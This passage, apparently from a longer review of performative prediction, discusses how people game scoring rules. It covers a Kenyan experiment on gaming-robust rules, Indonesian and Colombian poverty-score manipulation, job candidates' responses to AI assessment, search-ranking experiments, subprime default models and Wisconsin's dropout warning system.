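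The income predictions in the table come from the appendix and apply to rules that the researchers refitted after the experiment. For the standard rule they had deployed, the model predicted a disclosed error of $3.70, not $3.88. The appendix also gives predictions for intelligence, meaning an above-median score on a reasoning test. For intelligence, the disclosed errors are almost the same, at $4.988 for the standard rule and $4.975 for the robust one. The standard rule for intelligence doesn't use texts sent, the easiest behaviour to change, which may be why gaming affects it so little.

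### Where the model went wrong

Across all targets, the model predicted that the robust rules would beat the standard ones by $3.76 under disclosure, about seven times the realised difference. Its prediction for the robust rules was nearly right, but it greatly overestimated the damage to the standard ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works mainly by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that designers may not need to measure the costs precisely.

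The model predicted that disclosing the income rule would raise the typical error by 13 cents. But by the formula *b*/*c*, a person of average gaming ability would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts and making one more call, which would earn her about 5 cents more. Most of the predicted rise in error must therefore come from a few people who, in the model, are far more responsive than average.

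When the researchers first chose how much variation in gaming ability to build into the model, they had no results from full rules, so they picked a level at which the robust rules would differ noticeably from the standard ones. Once results came in, they checked the fit and kept this level, except in one week. Without the variation, the model was no better at predicting which disclosed rules would do well than if it had assumed that nobody responds to them.

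In the model, a rougher method does almost as well as the robust rule for predicting income. If a designer fits a standard rule using only the half of the features that are harder to change, the predicted error is $3.60 whether or not the app discloses the rule. That is about a cent more than the robust rule's error under disclosure. For intelligence, the same method does slightly worse than a standard rule that uses all the features, because it discards useful ones. A designer also still needs some estimate of how hard each feature is to change to know which ones to leave out.

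A survey might provide that estimate more cheaply. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, some of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for particular behaviours. The guesses correlated weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Using them still cut the predicted error of the disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, most of the way to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. They made almost no difference for the intelligence rule.

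### The cost of disclosure

Disclosing the standard rules raised their realised error from $3.78 to $4.64, or by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues call this increase the performance cost of transparency. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one would raise the error from $3.78 to $4.13, or by 9.3%. The robust rule therefore avoids 59% of the increase, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 19 percentage points.

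The 9.3% combines the effect of disclosure with that of switching rules. Disclosure raised the robust rules' error by 11%, from $3.71 when they were hidden.

These figures have changed between versions of the paper. In the July 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 17% and that of the robust rules by 6%. Moving from secret to disclosed rules reduced performance by less than 8% overall. The robust rules lost less performance than the standard ones in both the 2023 and 2025 versions, but the changes are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

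A designer can also estimate how much performance a rule will lose before disclosing it. For the robust rules, the model predicted a loss of 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. For the standard rules, it predicted that disclosure would more than double the error. A lender that used this model to decide whether it could safely publish its existing rule would have greatly overestimated the loss.

### Limits of the experiment

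Phone use predicted income so poorly that there was little accuracy to lose. Ten features explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the typical error was only about 1% smaller than if the app had guessed the average for everyone. The disclosed standard rule for income may have done worse than paying everyone the same amount. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time.

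The stakes were also modest, with participants earning about $3.50 to $4 a week on average under the disclosed rules, comparable to the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80. If a lender doubled every amount, the model implies that people would change their behaviour twice as much and gain four times as much from gaming. The robust rule should then have a larger advantage. But larger rewards could also lead people to use methods that nobody would use for $4, such as the 30 SIM cards in the Bloomberg case. Each challenge lasted only a week, so people had little time to find such methods or learn them from one another.

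The participants all lived close enough to visit a research office in Nairobi, and many dropped out. The researchers added about 1,000 people partway through to replace them, and about 970 people were still active in the first week of January 2020. The analysis includes only the weeks when a person accepted the challenge and uploaded data. People accepted before they saw the challenge, so the type of rule could not influence that decision, but it could still influence who uploaded data. Compared with other Kenyans, those who stayed may also have been more interested in small payments or more comfortable with the app.

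Nothing participants did to earn a payment could change the characteristic the researchers wanted to predict, so every response was gaming. Making more calls for a week, for example, doesn't raise a person's income. With actual loans, some responses could make borrowers more likely to repay. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people said wanting larger digital loans was one of their main reasons for saving in their mobile accounts. If those savings help borrowers repay, a rule that gave them less weight because people can change them could discourage useful saving.

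The method also assumes that the cost of gaming stays the same after the designer measures it. If the price of texts fell, or someone wrote a program that sent them automatically, people would game the rule more than the old estimates predicted. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a related error, in which the designer thought gaming cost twice as much as it did and ignored links between features. The squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the 3,961 of ordinary least squares. A designer could tolerate fairly large errors in that case, but would have to measure the costs again if the technology changed.

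### Departures from the plan

The researchers registered the trial in 2019 under the title *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. In the registration, they listed their main aims as measuring the cost of changing behaviours, how easily people can game rules, and whether disclosed rules are easier to game. They also planned to test the robust rules.

A later change to the analysis plan probably made the average advantage of the robust rules look larger. When choosing which characteristics to target in the final phase, the researchers favoured those for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets whose rules are more sensitive to gaming. The choice makes sense for testing whether the method can work, but the 11% improvement isn't an estimate for a typical prediction problem.

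Other changes were less worrying. A larger budget allowed the researchers to recruit more people, raise the maximum payment from 250 to 1,000 shillings and add four weeks to the final phase. They had to discard one week after a server failure and one target, age, after a coding mistake. They also found two mistakes in how they had fitted the robust rules, one affecting the estimated costs and the other the assumed spread of gaming ability. As measured by the final model, though, the median rule they deployed achieved 90% of the improvement that a correctly fitted one would have. These mistakes probably made the robust rules perform slightly worse, so they don't explain why those rules did better than the standard ones.

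Another concern is that some participants took part in both phases, so the researchers estimated the costs partly from people on whom they later tested the rules. When they excluded anyone they had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in the rule being tested, the errors after disclosure were $4.68 for the standard rules and $4.11 for the robust ones, almost the same as before.

### Decision trees and rules already in use

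According to the 2023 abstract, the robust rules outperformed "standard machine learning approaches". The claim in the 2025 abstract is narrower, that linear robust rules outperformed standard linear models such as LASSO. This matches the field experiment, which compared only linear rules. The experiment therefore did not show whether a robust linear rule would beat a more flexible standard rule, although in earlier research on digital credit, linear models predicted about as well as random forests, a popular flexible method.

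The 2023 version also extended the approach to decision trees, which sort people by a series of cutoffs, such as whether someone made more than 20 calls. This showed that the approach isn't restricted to linear rules, but the researchers did not test the extension on participants in Nairobi. The 2025 version omits the extension and leaves more complex rules to future work.

Decision trees are harder to make robust because people are rewarded only when a feature passes a cutoff. Someone with 19 calls may make two more to pass the cutoff, while someone with five may not make any. The formula *b*/*c* no longer describes how people respond, so the designer has to work out who would cross each cutoff in every tree she considers.

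In the experiment, the researchers could observe natural behaviour before any rule was in use. A lender with an existing rule can't, because its customers may already be gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues show that such a lender can still estimate both natural behaviour and how hard it is for customers to change it, provided the lender varies the rule's weights at random. Suppose a lender's rule adds 2 cents of credit for each call a customer makes in a week, and customers make 30 calls on average. The lender raises the rate to 3 cents for a random group, who then average 32. Each cent brings two extra calls, so the lender can infer that customers would make 26 calls if the rule ignored them.

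The lender never observes that 26. It comes from assuming that behaviour changes linearly with the reward, down to a reward of zero. In Nairobi, responses to rewards were roughly linear, but people seemed to respond less to deductions. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the estimates depend more on the model when a designer can't observe natural behaviour directly. They did not field-test this version of the method.

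## Other experiments on how people respond to being scored

Participants in the Kenya experiment knew that an app was paying them according to how they used their phones, and some could read the formula. People usually know less about the rule that scores them. A welfare office may show them only a questionnaire, and an employer may tell them only that software will assess them. Three other experiments each varied one thing at random. The first varied a question on an aid census, the second varied who or what job applicants were told would assess them, and the third varied the order of results on a search page.

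### A new question on an aid census

In poorer countries most households pay no income tax, so governments can't use tax records to tell who is poor. Many use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as the number of people in it, the type of roof and whether it owns a refrigerator. Such a formula works like a tax on the possessions it counts. In Indonesia, a household that fully understood the formula would have expected to lose about 15 cents in benefits for each extra dollar it consumed. When England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth, people boarded up their windows to reduce the tax.

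In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether Indonesians do anything similar. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households, about 40% of the population, to decide who would be eligible for aid. Officials held meetings in every village to explain this purpose, but kept the formula secret. The researchers varied the questionnaire across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers in some provinces asked whether a household owned a flat-screen television, and those in the others asked how many rooms its home had. A second question, varied separately, was about SIM cards in some provinces and modern toilets in the others.

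The government usually repeats its questions from one census to the next, so households could expect the new ones to matter in future. Households in different provinces were asked different questions, but the government left the new questions out of the formula, so the answers to them had no effect on who got aid.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 291,000 households about all four items. The share of households reporting a television was 1.7 percentage points lower in provinces where the census had asked about televisions. Only about 11% of households reported one, so this is a 15% fall. Households did not report fewer SIM cards, rooms or toilets where the census had asked about those. By March 2017 the gap in televisions had shrunk to 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain.

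The survey alone can't show whether people had gone without televisions or only denied having them, so Banerjee and colleagues obtained a market research firm's figures, which covered 85% to 90% of large flat-screen television sales. Sales would have had to fall by 61% in six months to produce the gap in the survey. Instead, they were about 5% higher where the census had asked about televisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that at least 96% of the gap came from how people answered the survey.

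The 96% is less certain than it sounds, because the firm released sales only for four large groups of provinces. In two of the three statistical models, asking about SIM cards appears to have raised television sales by about a fifth. That effect is unlikely to be real, so the groups probably differed for other reasons. A difference of a fifth is still much too small to hide a fall of 61%. So people mostly changed their answers rather than their purchases, but a modest fall in purchases could have gone unnoticed. The phone companies' records are even less informative, because they can't rule out a fall of a third in active SIM cards.

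False answers and forgone purchases look the same to an analyst who refits the formula. In both cases the records show fewer televisions among households that are no richer or poorer than before, so both count as gaming. But a household loses much more by never buying a television than by hiding one under a tarpaulin until the interviewer leaves. If the formula counted livestock or toilets, going without could reduce a family's income or harm its health. Stricter checks would make lying harder, but they might also push some households into going without instead.

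A 15% fall in reported televisions would only slightly reduce the accuracy of a formula with dozens of other inputs. Of every 1,000 households, about 17 would hide a television and roughly 890 would truly have none, so a report of no television would still be true 98% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that denying a television raises the chance of qualifying for aid by about 12 percentage points for many owners. If all 17 gained that much, about two extra households in every 1,000 would qualify.

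That calculation assumes that people lie to the census as often as they did to the later survey. They may lie more to the census, because only the census decides who gets aid. The researchers also measured the average over all households, although only 40% had been interviewed for the census. If nobody else changed their answers, more than a third of the television owners among those interviewed must have hidden their sets. Alternatively, word of the question may have spread, perhaps through the village meetings.

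Banerjee and colleagues offer some speculative explanations for why only reports of televisions fell. They estimate that lying about any of the other three items would have raised the chance of qualifying by only 3.5 to 7 percentage points. An interviewer can also see a toilet or count rooms, and SIM cards are too common to mark a household as rich. The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. Without the control variables they used to make the estimate more precise, the fall in reported televisions is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing four items.

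The finding applies to a long, secret formula. Banerjee and colleagues expect simple rules to cause more distortion. The charity GiveDirectly used such a rule in its early programmes, which gave money to households with thatched roofs. In Colombia, where the formula for the poverty score became public, people manipulated the score itself.

### Job candidates who think an AI is judging them

Households in Indonesia reacted to a question that might count against them, whereas Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, kept the task the same and changed who would supposedly judge the answers. The University of St. Gallen's summary, *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, including real job applications as well as online experiments. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves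 as more analytical and less intuitive. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, attributes this to a belief that AI values analytical traits most.

In one of the experiments, 2,370 people presented themselves by ranking a list of attributes. A lower score on the ranking meant that they presented themselves as more analytical. The median score was 20 for people who expected a human judge and 19 for those who expected an AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009), but it is small (effect size *r* = 0.06). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one expecting an AI would present themselves as more analytical about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

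A third group also expected an AI, but first had to write down why an algorithm could focus on emotions and intuition. Their median was 21, so they presented themselves as *less* analytical than people who expected a human. This supports the explanation that candidates act on what they believe the judge wants. But the prompt was heavy-handed, as the researchers acknowledge, and an employer's short notice about its software might have much less effect.

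The shift matters to an employer whose rule was learned from the records of earlier candidates. Those candidates thought a person would read their answers, so the rule links answers meant for a person to later success at work. Once candidates learn that software does the scoring, they answer differently, but the employer still applies the same rule.

The harm depends on whose scores change. An *r* of 0.06 corresponds to a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations. Suppose an employer invites the 10% of candidates with the highest analytical scores, and the scores follow a bell curve. If every candidate's score rises by 0.12 standard deviations, 12.3% will pass the old cutoff. But their order stays the same, so the employer can raise the cutoff and invite the same people as before.

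Now suppose that half the candidates raise their scores by 0.24 and the other half don't react, which gives the same average shift. If the employer again raises the cutoff until 10% pass, the candidates who adapted will get 60% of the invitations, although they are no better at the job. As in the college example when only some applicants had coaching, raising the cutoff can't undo this. The experiment gives the average shift, which is compatible with either case.

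The theory's remedy for gaming is to give analytical answers less weight. This would probably not reduce the shift here, because the candidates didn't know how their answers were weighted. They would presumably have emphasised their analytical side even if the software ignored it or preferred intuitive people. Retraining wouldn't remove the cause either, as long as candidates still believed that AI favours analytical people.

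According to the St. Gallen summary, the researchers analysed how participants described and presented themselves, which shows a change in behaviour but not how much accuracy an employer loses. To measure that loss, they would have had to apply one scoring rule to both groups and compare its predictions with how people later did at work. In a later article, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026), they write that the shift threatens the validity of AI-based assessments and makes candidates' self-presentations more uniform, which would leave a rule fewer differences between candidates to base its predictions on.

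The loss is plausible, but candidates may have exaggerated their empathy and intuition for human recruiters, in which case how they describe themselves to an AI could be more accurate. Only data on their later performance could show which is true.

### Performative power

On digital platforms, the company that makes the predictions can also change them for everyone at once. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of how much influence this gives it, which they call performative power. It is the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it in four steps:

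1. Choose the people to study, such as the viewers of a video platform.
2. Choose what to record about each of them, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and a way to measure how far apart two records are.
3. List the actions the company could take, such as the ranking algorithms it could deploy.
4. For each action, work out how far the average person's record would move from where it is now. Performative power is the largest of these averages.

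The result depends on all of these choices, so a company doesn't have a single level of performative power. A platform may have a lot of influence over what viewers watch and little over what creators film. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an investigator can use the measure to assess either what a platform could do or what it has already done.

Performative power is the furthest the data can move under any rule on the list. Unlike the sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem, it doesn't depend on how much the rule changes. A company with little performative power has little to gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a rule fitted to past data exceeds that of the performatively optimal rule by at most 4*LP*, where *P* is performative power and *L*, as before, limits how fast the error changes with the data.

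Competition reduces performative power because people can go elsewhere. In the college example, a place was worth $1,000 and each point of coaching cost $100. If every applicant also has an offer from another college that is worth $600 to her, she will spend at most $400 on coaching, which buys four points, and the most accurate cutoff falls from 60 to 54. Hardt and colleagues also analyse two companies that offer the same service and compete for the same people. Under their assumptions, both companies end up with no performative power, because people would leave either one if it raised its standard.

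An outsider can find a lower limit on a platform's performative power without knowing how the platform works. The definition takes the largest effect of any action, so measuring the effect of one action is enough. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated that an advertisement gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top slot than in the second. Advertisements in the second slot get about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the platform can raise an advertisement's click rate by at least a fifth by swapping it with the one above.

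### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such effects directly on Google and Bing, without help from either company. They wrote a Chrome extension that hides a results page as it loads, applies a randomly chosen arrangement and then displays the page. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. The extension swaps results or hides advertisements and shopping boxes, but never adds anything. If someone repeats a search, the extension keeps the same arrangement.

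Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension for their everyday searches. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, because people might have been thinking about the study then, and also dropped some clicks that the extension could not classify reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

| Change | Search engine | Fall in click rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
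|---|---|---|---|
| Top result moved to second place | Google | 19 | 44% |
| Top result moved to third place | Google | 27 | 63% |
| Second result moved to third place | Google | 6 | 39% |
| Top result moved to second place | Bing | 26 | 53% |

On Google, people clicked on the top result 43% of the time when it was in its usual place and 24% of the time when it was one place lower, a relative fall of 44% (the paper's introduction gives 42%). The Bing estimate comes from only about 500 clicks and is much less precise.

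Other elements on the page also draw clicks away from the top result. The researchers looked separately at the clicks, about 3% of the total, that came from Google pages that normally include a shopping box. On those pages, the box reduced clicks on the top result by 23%. The box and a demotion by one place together reduced them by 53%, and adding advertisements brought the reduction to 66%.

If the recorded outcome is whether a person clicks on Google's top result, these figures imply that Google's performative power is at least 27 percentage points. They don't set an upper limit, because Google could make larger changes than the researchers tested, such as moving a result to the tenth page. The researchers avoided large changes because people who noticed worse results might have searched differently afterwards. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission investigation,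 had to stop after a week for that reason.

The investigation was about Google's treatment of rival shopping comparison sites. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a hypothetical calculation for such cases. Suppose a rival gets 80% of its referred visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If Google can divert 53% of these visitors, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 53% is the experiment's 66% reduced by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place.

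In the experiment, whichever result the extension put on top got the most clicks, even if Google had ranked it third. A search engine that retrained on raw clicks alone would therefore tend to keep almost any order of the top three it started with, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the tested rankings as close to performatively stable. But Google's own top result got more clicks in the top place than the other results did there. That difference looks like what Hardt called a stable signal, and an engine that corrected for position could learn from it.

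The sample was narrow, consisting of 85 people whom the researchers recruited personally. Each supplied more than 500 clicks on average, so the experiment describes their habits in detail but is a weaker guide to other people's. The Commission's decision gives some support for applying the result more widely, since it reported a fall of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result dropped by two places. The extension also changed one page at a time. If Google reordered everyone's results for months, visitors might learn to look further down the page, and website owners would probably change their sites to regain their rank.

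### Why the responses differ in size

In all three experiments, people responded to a system whose formula they didn't know. This is surprising because in the Kenya experiment, most estimated changes under hidden rules went in the direction that wasn't rewarded. One reason may be that some rules are easier to guess. A television is an obvious sign of wealth, and Indonesian households seem to have picked out the item that would have counted most. Few people could guess how their text messages relate to their income. Job candidates also had a guess, but whether it helped them would depend on the software. Search users didn't have to guess, because they weren't trying to influence a score.

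The effort involved explains some of the difference in the size of the effects. Search users could click near the top of the page as they always do, and the ranking moved 44% of the top result's clicks. Denying that one owns a television takes a small lie, and reported ownership fell by 15%. Giving up a television is a sacrifice, and the sales figures show no sign that people did so. The job candidates don't fit this pattern, since calling oneself analytical takes almost no effort, yet the shift was tiny. Perhaps many of them didn't share the belief about AI, or had too little at stake to bother.

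The experiments also measured responses after different lengths of time. The search experiment measured an immediate reaction. The fall in reported televisions was present after six months but gone after a year and a half, and Banerjee and colleagues don't establish why. A government that had refitted its formula to the 2016 survey would have adjusted it for a distortion that no longer existed in 2017.

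None of these figures gives the sensitivity in the convergence theorem. The census either asked about televisions or did not, and the candidates faced either an AI or a human. The Kenya experiment comes closer because the researchers varied the payment for each action. It is also the only one of the four experiments that compared a rule's error when people didn't know the formula with its error when they did.

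## Records of deployed systems: lending, welfare, schools and hiring

Experiments like these are short, and the researchers choose what to vary. Lenders, welfare offices and schools have used scores for years in decisions that affect people's mortgages, health insurance and diplomas. But nobody assigned those scores at random, so researchers need a comparison in the records that separates the effect of using the score from other changes over the same years.

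### Mortgages sold on the strength of recorded facts

Analysts fit a mortgage default model to old loans. It predicts how likely a new borrower is to stop paying, using facts such as her credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer who meets the borrower often also knows things like how secure her job is and whether she has large expenses coming up, examples given in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of research by one of its professors. Economists call this soft information.

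A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look beyond the recorded facts about the borrower. In the years before 2007, American subprime lenders, who served people with weak credit histories, increasingly bundled their loans and sold them to investors, a practice known as securitisation. The investors saw only the recorded facts and based their price on them, so a lender that planned to sell a loan gained little by asking about anything else.

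Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. They fitted a default model to loans from a period of low securitisation and used it to predict defaults on loans from a period of high securitisation. The model systematically underpredicted defaults among the borrowers for whom soft information is most valuable.

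An invented example shows why the errors would fall there. Suppose 100 self-employed people who look identical on paper apply for a mortgage. Half have steady work and would default 5% of the time, while the rest would default 25% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans talks to the applicants and lends only to those with steady work, so its records show a default rate of 5%. A lender that sells its loans accepts all 100, and 15% default. Lenders learn less from talking to salaried applicants. Say half of them would default 4% of the time and the other half 6%.

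| Applicants | Default rate when lenders ask (the model's prediction) | Default rate when they stop asking |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 5% | 15% |
| Salaried | 4% | 5% |

In this example, the old records covered only people who had passed an unrecorded check, and the model's predictions were right only for such people. The predictions failed because the deployers dropped the check, not because the borrowers changed or their files were wrong.

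The fall in American house prices that began around 2006 could also explain the errors, since it would have raised defaults whatever information lenders had collected. The errors were concentrated among borrowers about whom lenders can learn a lot through conversation. This is some evidence against the house-price explanation, because a general fall in prices should not affect those borrowers more than others. But they may also have had the least savings, in which case falling prices would have hit them hardest.

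As a second piece of evidence, Rajan and colleagues found that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. A lender that keeps its loans will charge more to a borrower with an insecure job, so the rate reflects some of what the loan officer learned. If the lender stops asking, borrowers with the same recorded facts pay the same rate. House prices explain this finding less easily, because they can't change what a lender knew when it set the rate. They could still weaken the link between rates and defaults if more defaults came to depend on where the house was.

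So the evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the failure it caused. An and colleagues reported in 2012 that a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by roughly 40%, but that shortfall includes the effects of anything else that went wrong for the 2006 borrowers. Default models can evidently fail without private securitisation, since they have also failed in a period when it hardly existed.

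It is also debatable how much of this counts as a performative effect. Investors could buy loans from lenders they had never met because the recorded facts seemed enough to price the loans. To the extent that this reliance made lenders stop asking about anything else, using the model made its predictions worse. But if securitisation grew for other reasons, such as cheap credit, the change in lending was partly ordinary drift. Either way, Lucas described this kind of failure, and Rajan and colleagues warn that regulations based on such models could fail in the same way.

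Refitting the model would have raised the prediction for the self-employed applicants to 15%, which would be correct as long as lenders kept ignoring soft information. But a default can come years after the loan, so investors would have bought many loans at the old price before the problem appeared in the records.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test to decide who could receive social benefits. Municipal staff asked households roughly two dozen questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 for a wider range of benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews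 and processed the answers itself.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that officials exploited this system in two stages. At first, many people thought being interviewed was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, an abrupt drop appeared at exactly 47 in the distribution of scores, and it grew over the following years.

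Bunching is a pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a cutoff. It works as a test for manipulation because most other influences on the scores don't change abruptly at the cutoff. A recession makes many families poorer and shifts the whole distribution to the left, but it shouldn't leave many families just below the cutoff and few just above it. Suppose 60 families score within three points below the cutoff and 60 within three points above it. If an official moves 15 families from the upper group to the lower one by reducing their scores, the counts become 75 and 45. The gap suggests manipulation even if nobody can tell which 15 families benefited.

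The test misses manipulation that pushes scores well below the cutoff of 47. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Camacho and Conover describe a municipality that interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Their records all showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person.

To catch such cases, Camacho and Conover searched for municipalities where an unusually large share of families gave almost identical answers in the same month. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national household survey. Poor families may resemble one another more than rich ones do, which would explain part of this difference, but it would hardly explain 45,000 matching interviews in a day.

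They also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the official scores, including the drop at 47. In most places, then, somebody had entered answers that produced a lower score, rather than typing in the score itself. The exceptions included four municipalities that recorded whole-number scores the formula could not have generated.

The draft tests several innocent explanations for the drop:

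- The formula might produce more scores below 47 than above it. Of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, though, the number that lead to each score changes smoothly around 47.
- The economy might have pushed families below the cutoff, since output fell by 4.2% in 1999. The researchers applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which answers had no bearing on benefits. None of these showed a drop at 47.
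- Municipalities might have interviewed their poorer areas later. The researchers found no significant shift towards poorer municipalities, and the mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods within municipalities stayed fairly constant. Even if it had changed, that would have moved the whole distribution instead of cutting it off at one score.

The household surveys are the most convincing of these checks because they show what the scores looked like when nobody had a reason to alter them. They don't show who altered the scores later. Families could lie, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But families would have needed the formula to aim for 47, and the drop appeared just after officials received the formula.

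Evidence from elections also suggests that officials were responsible. In Camacho and Conover's model, a mayor lowers more scores when an extra vote is worth more to him and fewer when he is more likely to get caught. They compared the closeness of the previous mayoral election with the size of the drop in the six months before the next one. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the drop was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no such link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Drops were slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but this evidence is weaker because such places differ in other ways. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or their own later careers.

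Camacho and Conover estimate in the draft that about three million people, in a country of some 40 million, had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and the money involved was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Camacho and Conover acknowledge that lowering the scores of people in real need could have done good, so not all of that money was necessarily wasted. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of exactly 47 lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for local prices. Those with scores up to 25 had $36, and those above 75 had $682. A family whose score was lowered from 50 to 46 was therefore much closer to the poorest than to the rich. But if mayors chose families for their votes, the benefits went to people with connections,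 and that money was not available for poorer families.

Refitting the formula would not have helped, because the problem was in the answers that municipalities entered. Scores based on honest answers in the government's surveys had no suspicious drop. New weights would have led to new false answers as soon as officials learned them. For its second census, which began in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire, kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for a cutoff, but people can still guess which answers make them look poor, as Indonesian households apparently did with televisions. Bottia and colleagues reported in 2008 that individuals had manipulated the second Colombian census too.

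### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

A rule can stay accurate after people start relying on it. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, kept ranking students well for years. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department used it to predict whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. The system combined several methods based on decision trees and used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores, race, family income and the make-up of the school. School staff could log on to a website to see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

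*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 students who received a score in eighth grade (about age 13) and whose graduation records were later available.

| Label | Predicted chance of graduating on time | Share of students | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | below about 75.5% | 11% | just under 70% |
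| Moderate risk | about 75.5% to 81.5% | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | above about 81.5% | 83% | nearly 97% |

In random pairs of one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the graduate had the better score 80% of the time. An estimate made before the system had a track record was 86%. The drop could mean that schools helped the students with the worst scores, but it could also come from ordinary drift or a first test that overstated accuracy.

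The predicted percentages were much less reliable than the ranking. They consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and did so more for white students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

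A warning is supposed to make its own prediction wrong, because the school sees it and helps the student graduate. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike, but the state recommended that schools attend first to the ones labelled high risk. The comparison would be misleading if schools had moved particular students over the line, as Colombian officials did with families, but the scores showed no bunching at the line.

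The high-risk label raised the share of students who graduated on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the comparison included only 1,888 students, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. A difference of 5 points is substantial because it is about the gap between a school with a below-average graduation rate and one well above average.

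The main estimate of 5 points also depends on how close to the cutoff a student's score must be to count. Perdomo and colleagues first included scores within one percentage point of the cutoff. When they doubled this range, the estimate fell to 2.4 points, and when they halved it, the estimate rose to 5.7. They regard these results as similar because all the intervals include zero. Still, the estimate based on the most students is the smallest, which is a reason to be cautious about the 5-point estimate.

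A second test looked for effects at all scores, not only those near the cutoffs. If scores influence graduation, adding a student's score to the facts used to compute it should improve predictions of whether she graduates. Adding the scores made almost no difference, but the test was weak because it works only if similar students received different scores, and the models changed little from year to year.

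Neither test measures the effect of the system as a whole. Students with a moderate label may also have received help, so the comparison at the line may understate the benefit of having any warning. The label could also do harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student from Milwaukee objects that calling children high risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". If some teachers gave up on labelled students while others helped them, the estimate would show only the net effect.

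### Why the ranking survived

The simplest explanation for the lasting accuracy is that schools did little that would change it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state neither prescribed how schools should act on a score nor systematically recorded what they did. It advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but whether those students got counselling or tutoring depended on what each school could offer. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year between 2018 and 2021, so failure to use the system can't alone explain the lasting accuracy. Trials elsewhere found little effect. In one, the federal government randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system in 2014. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but not suspensions or low grades.

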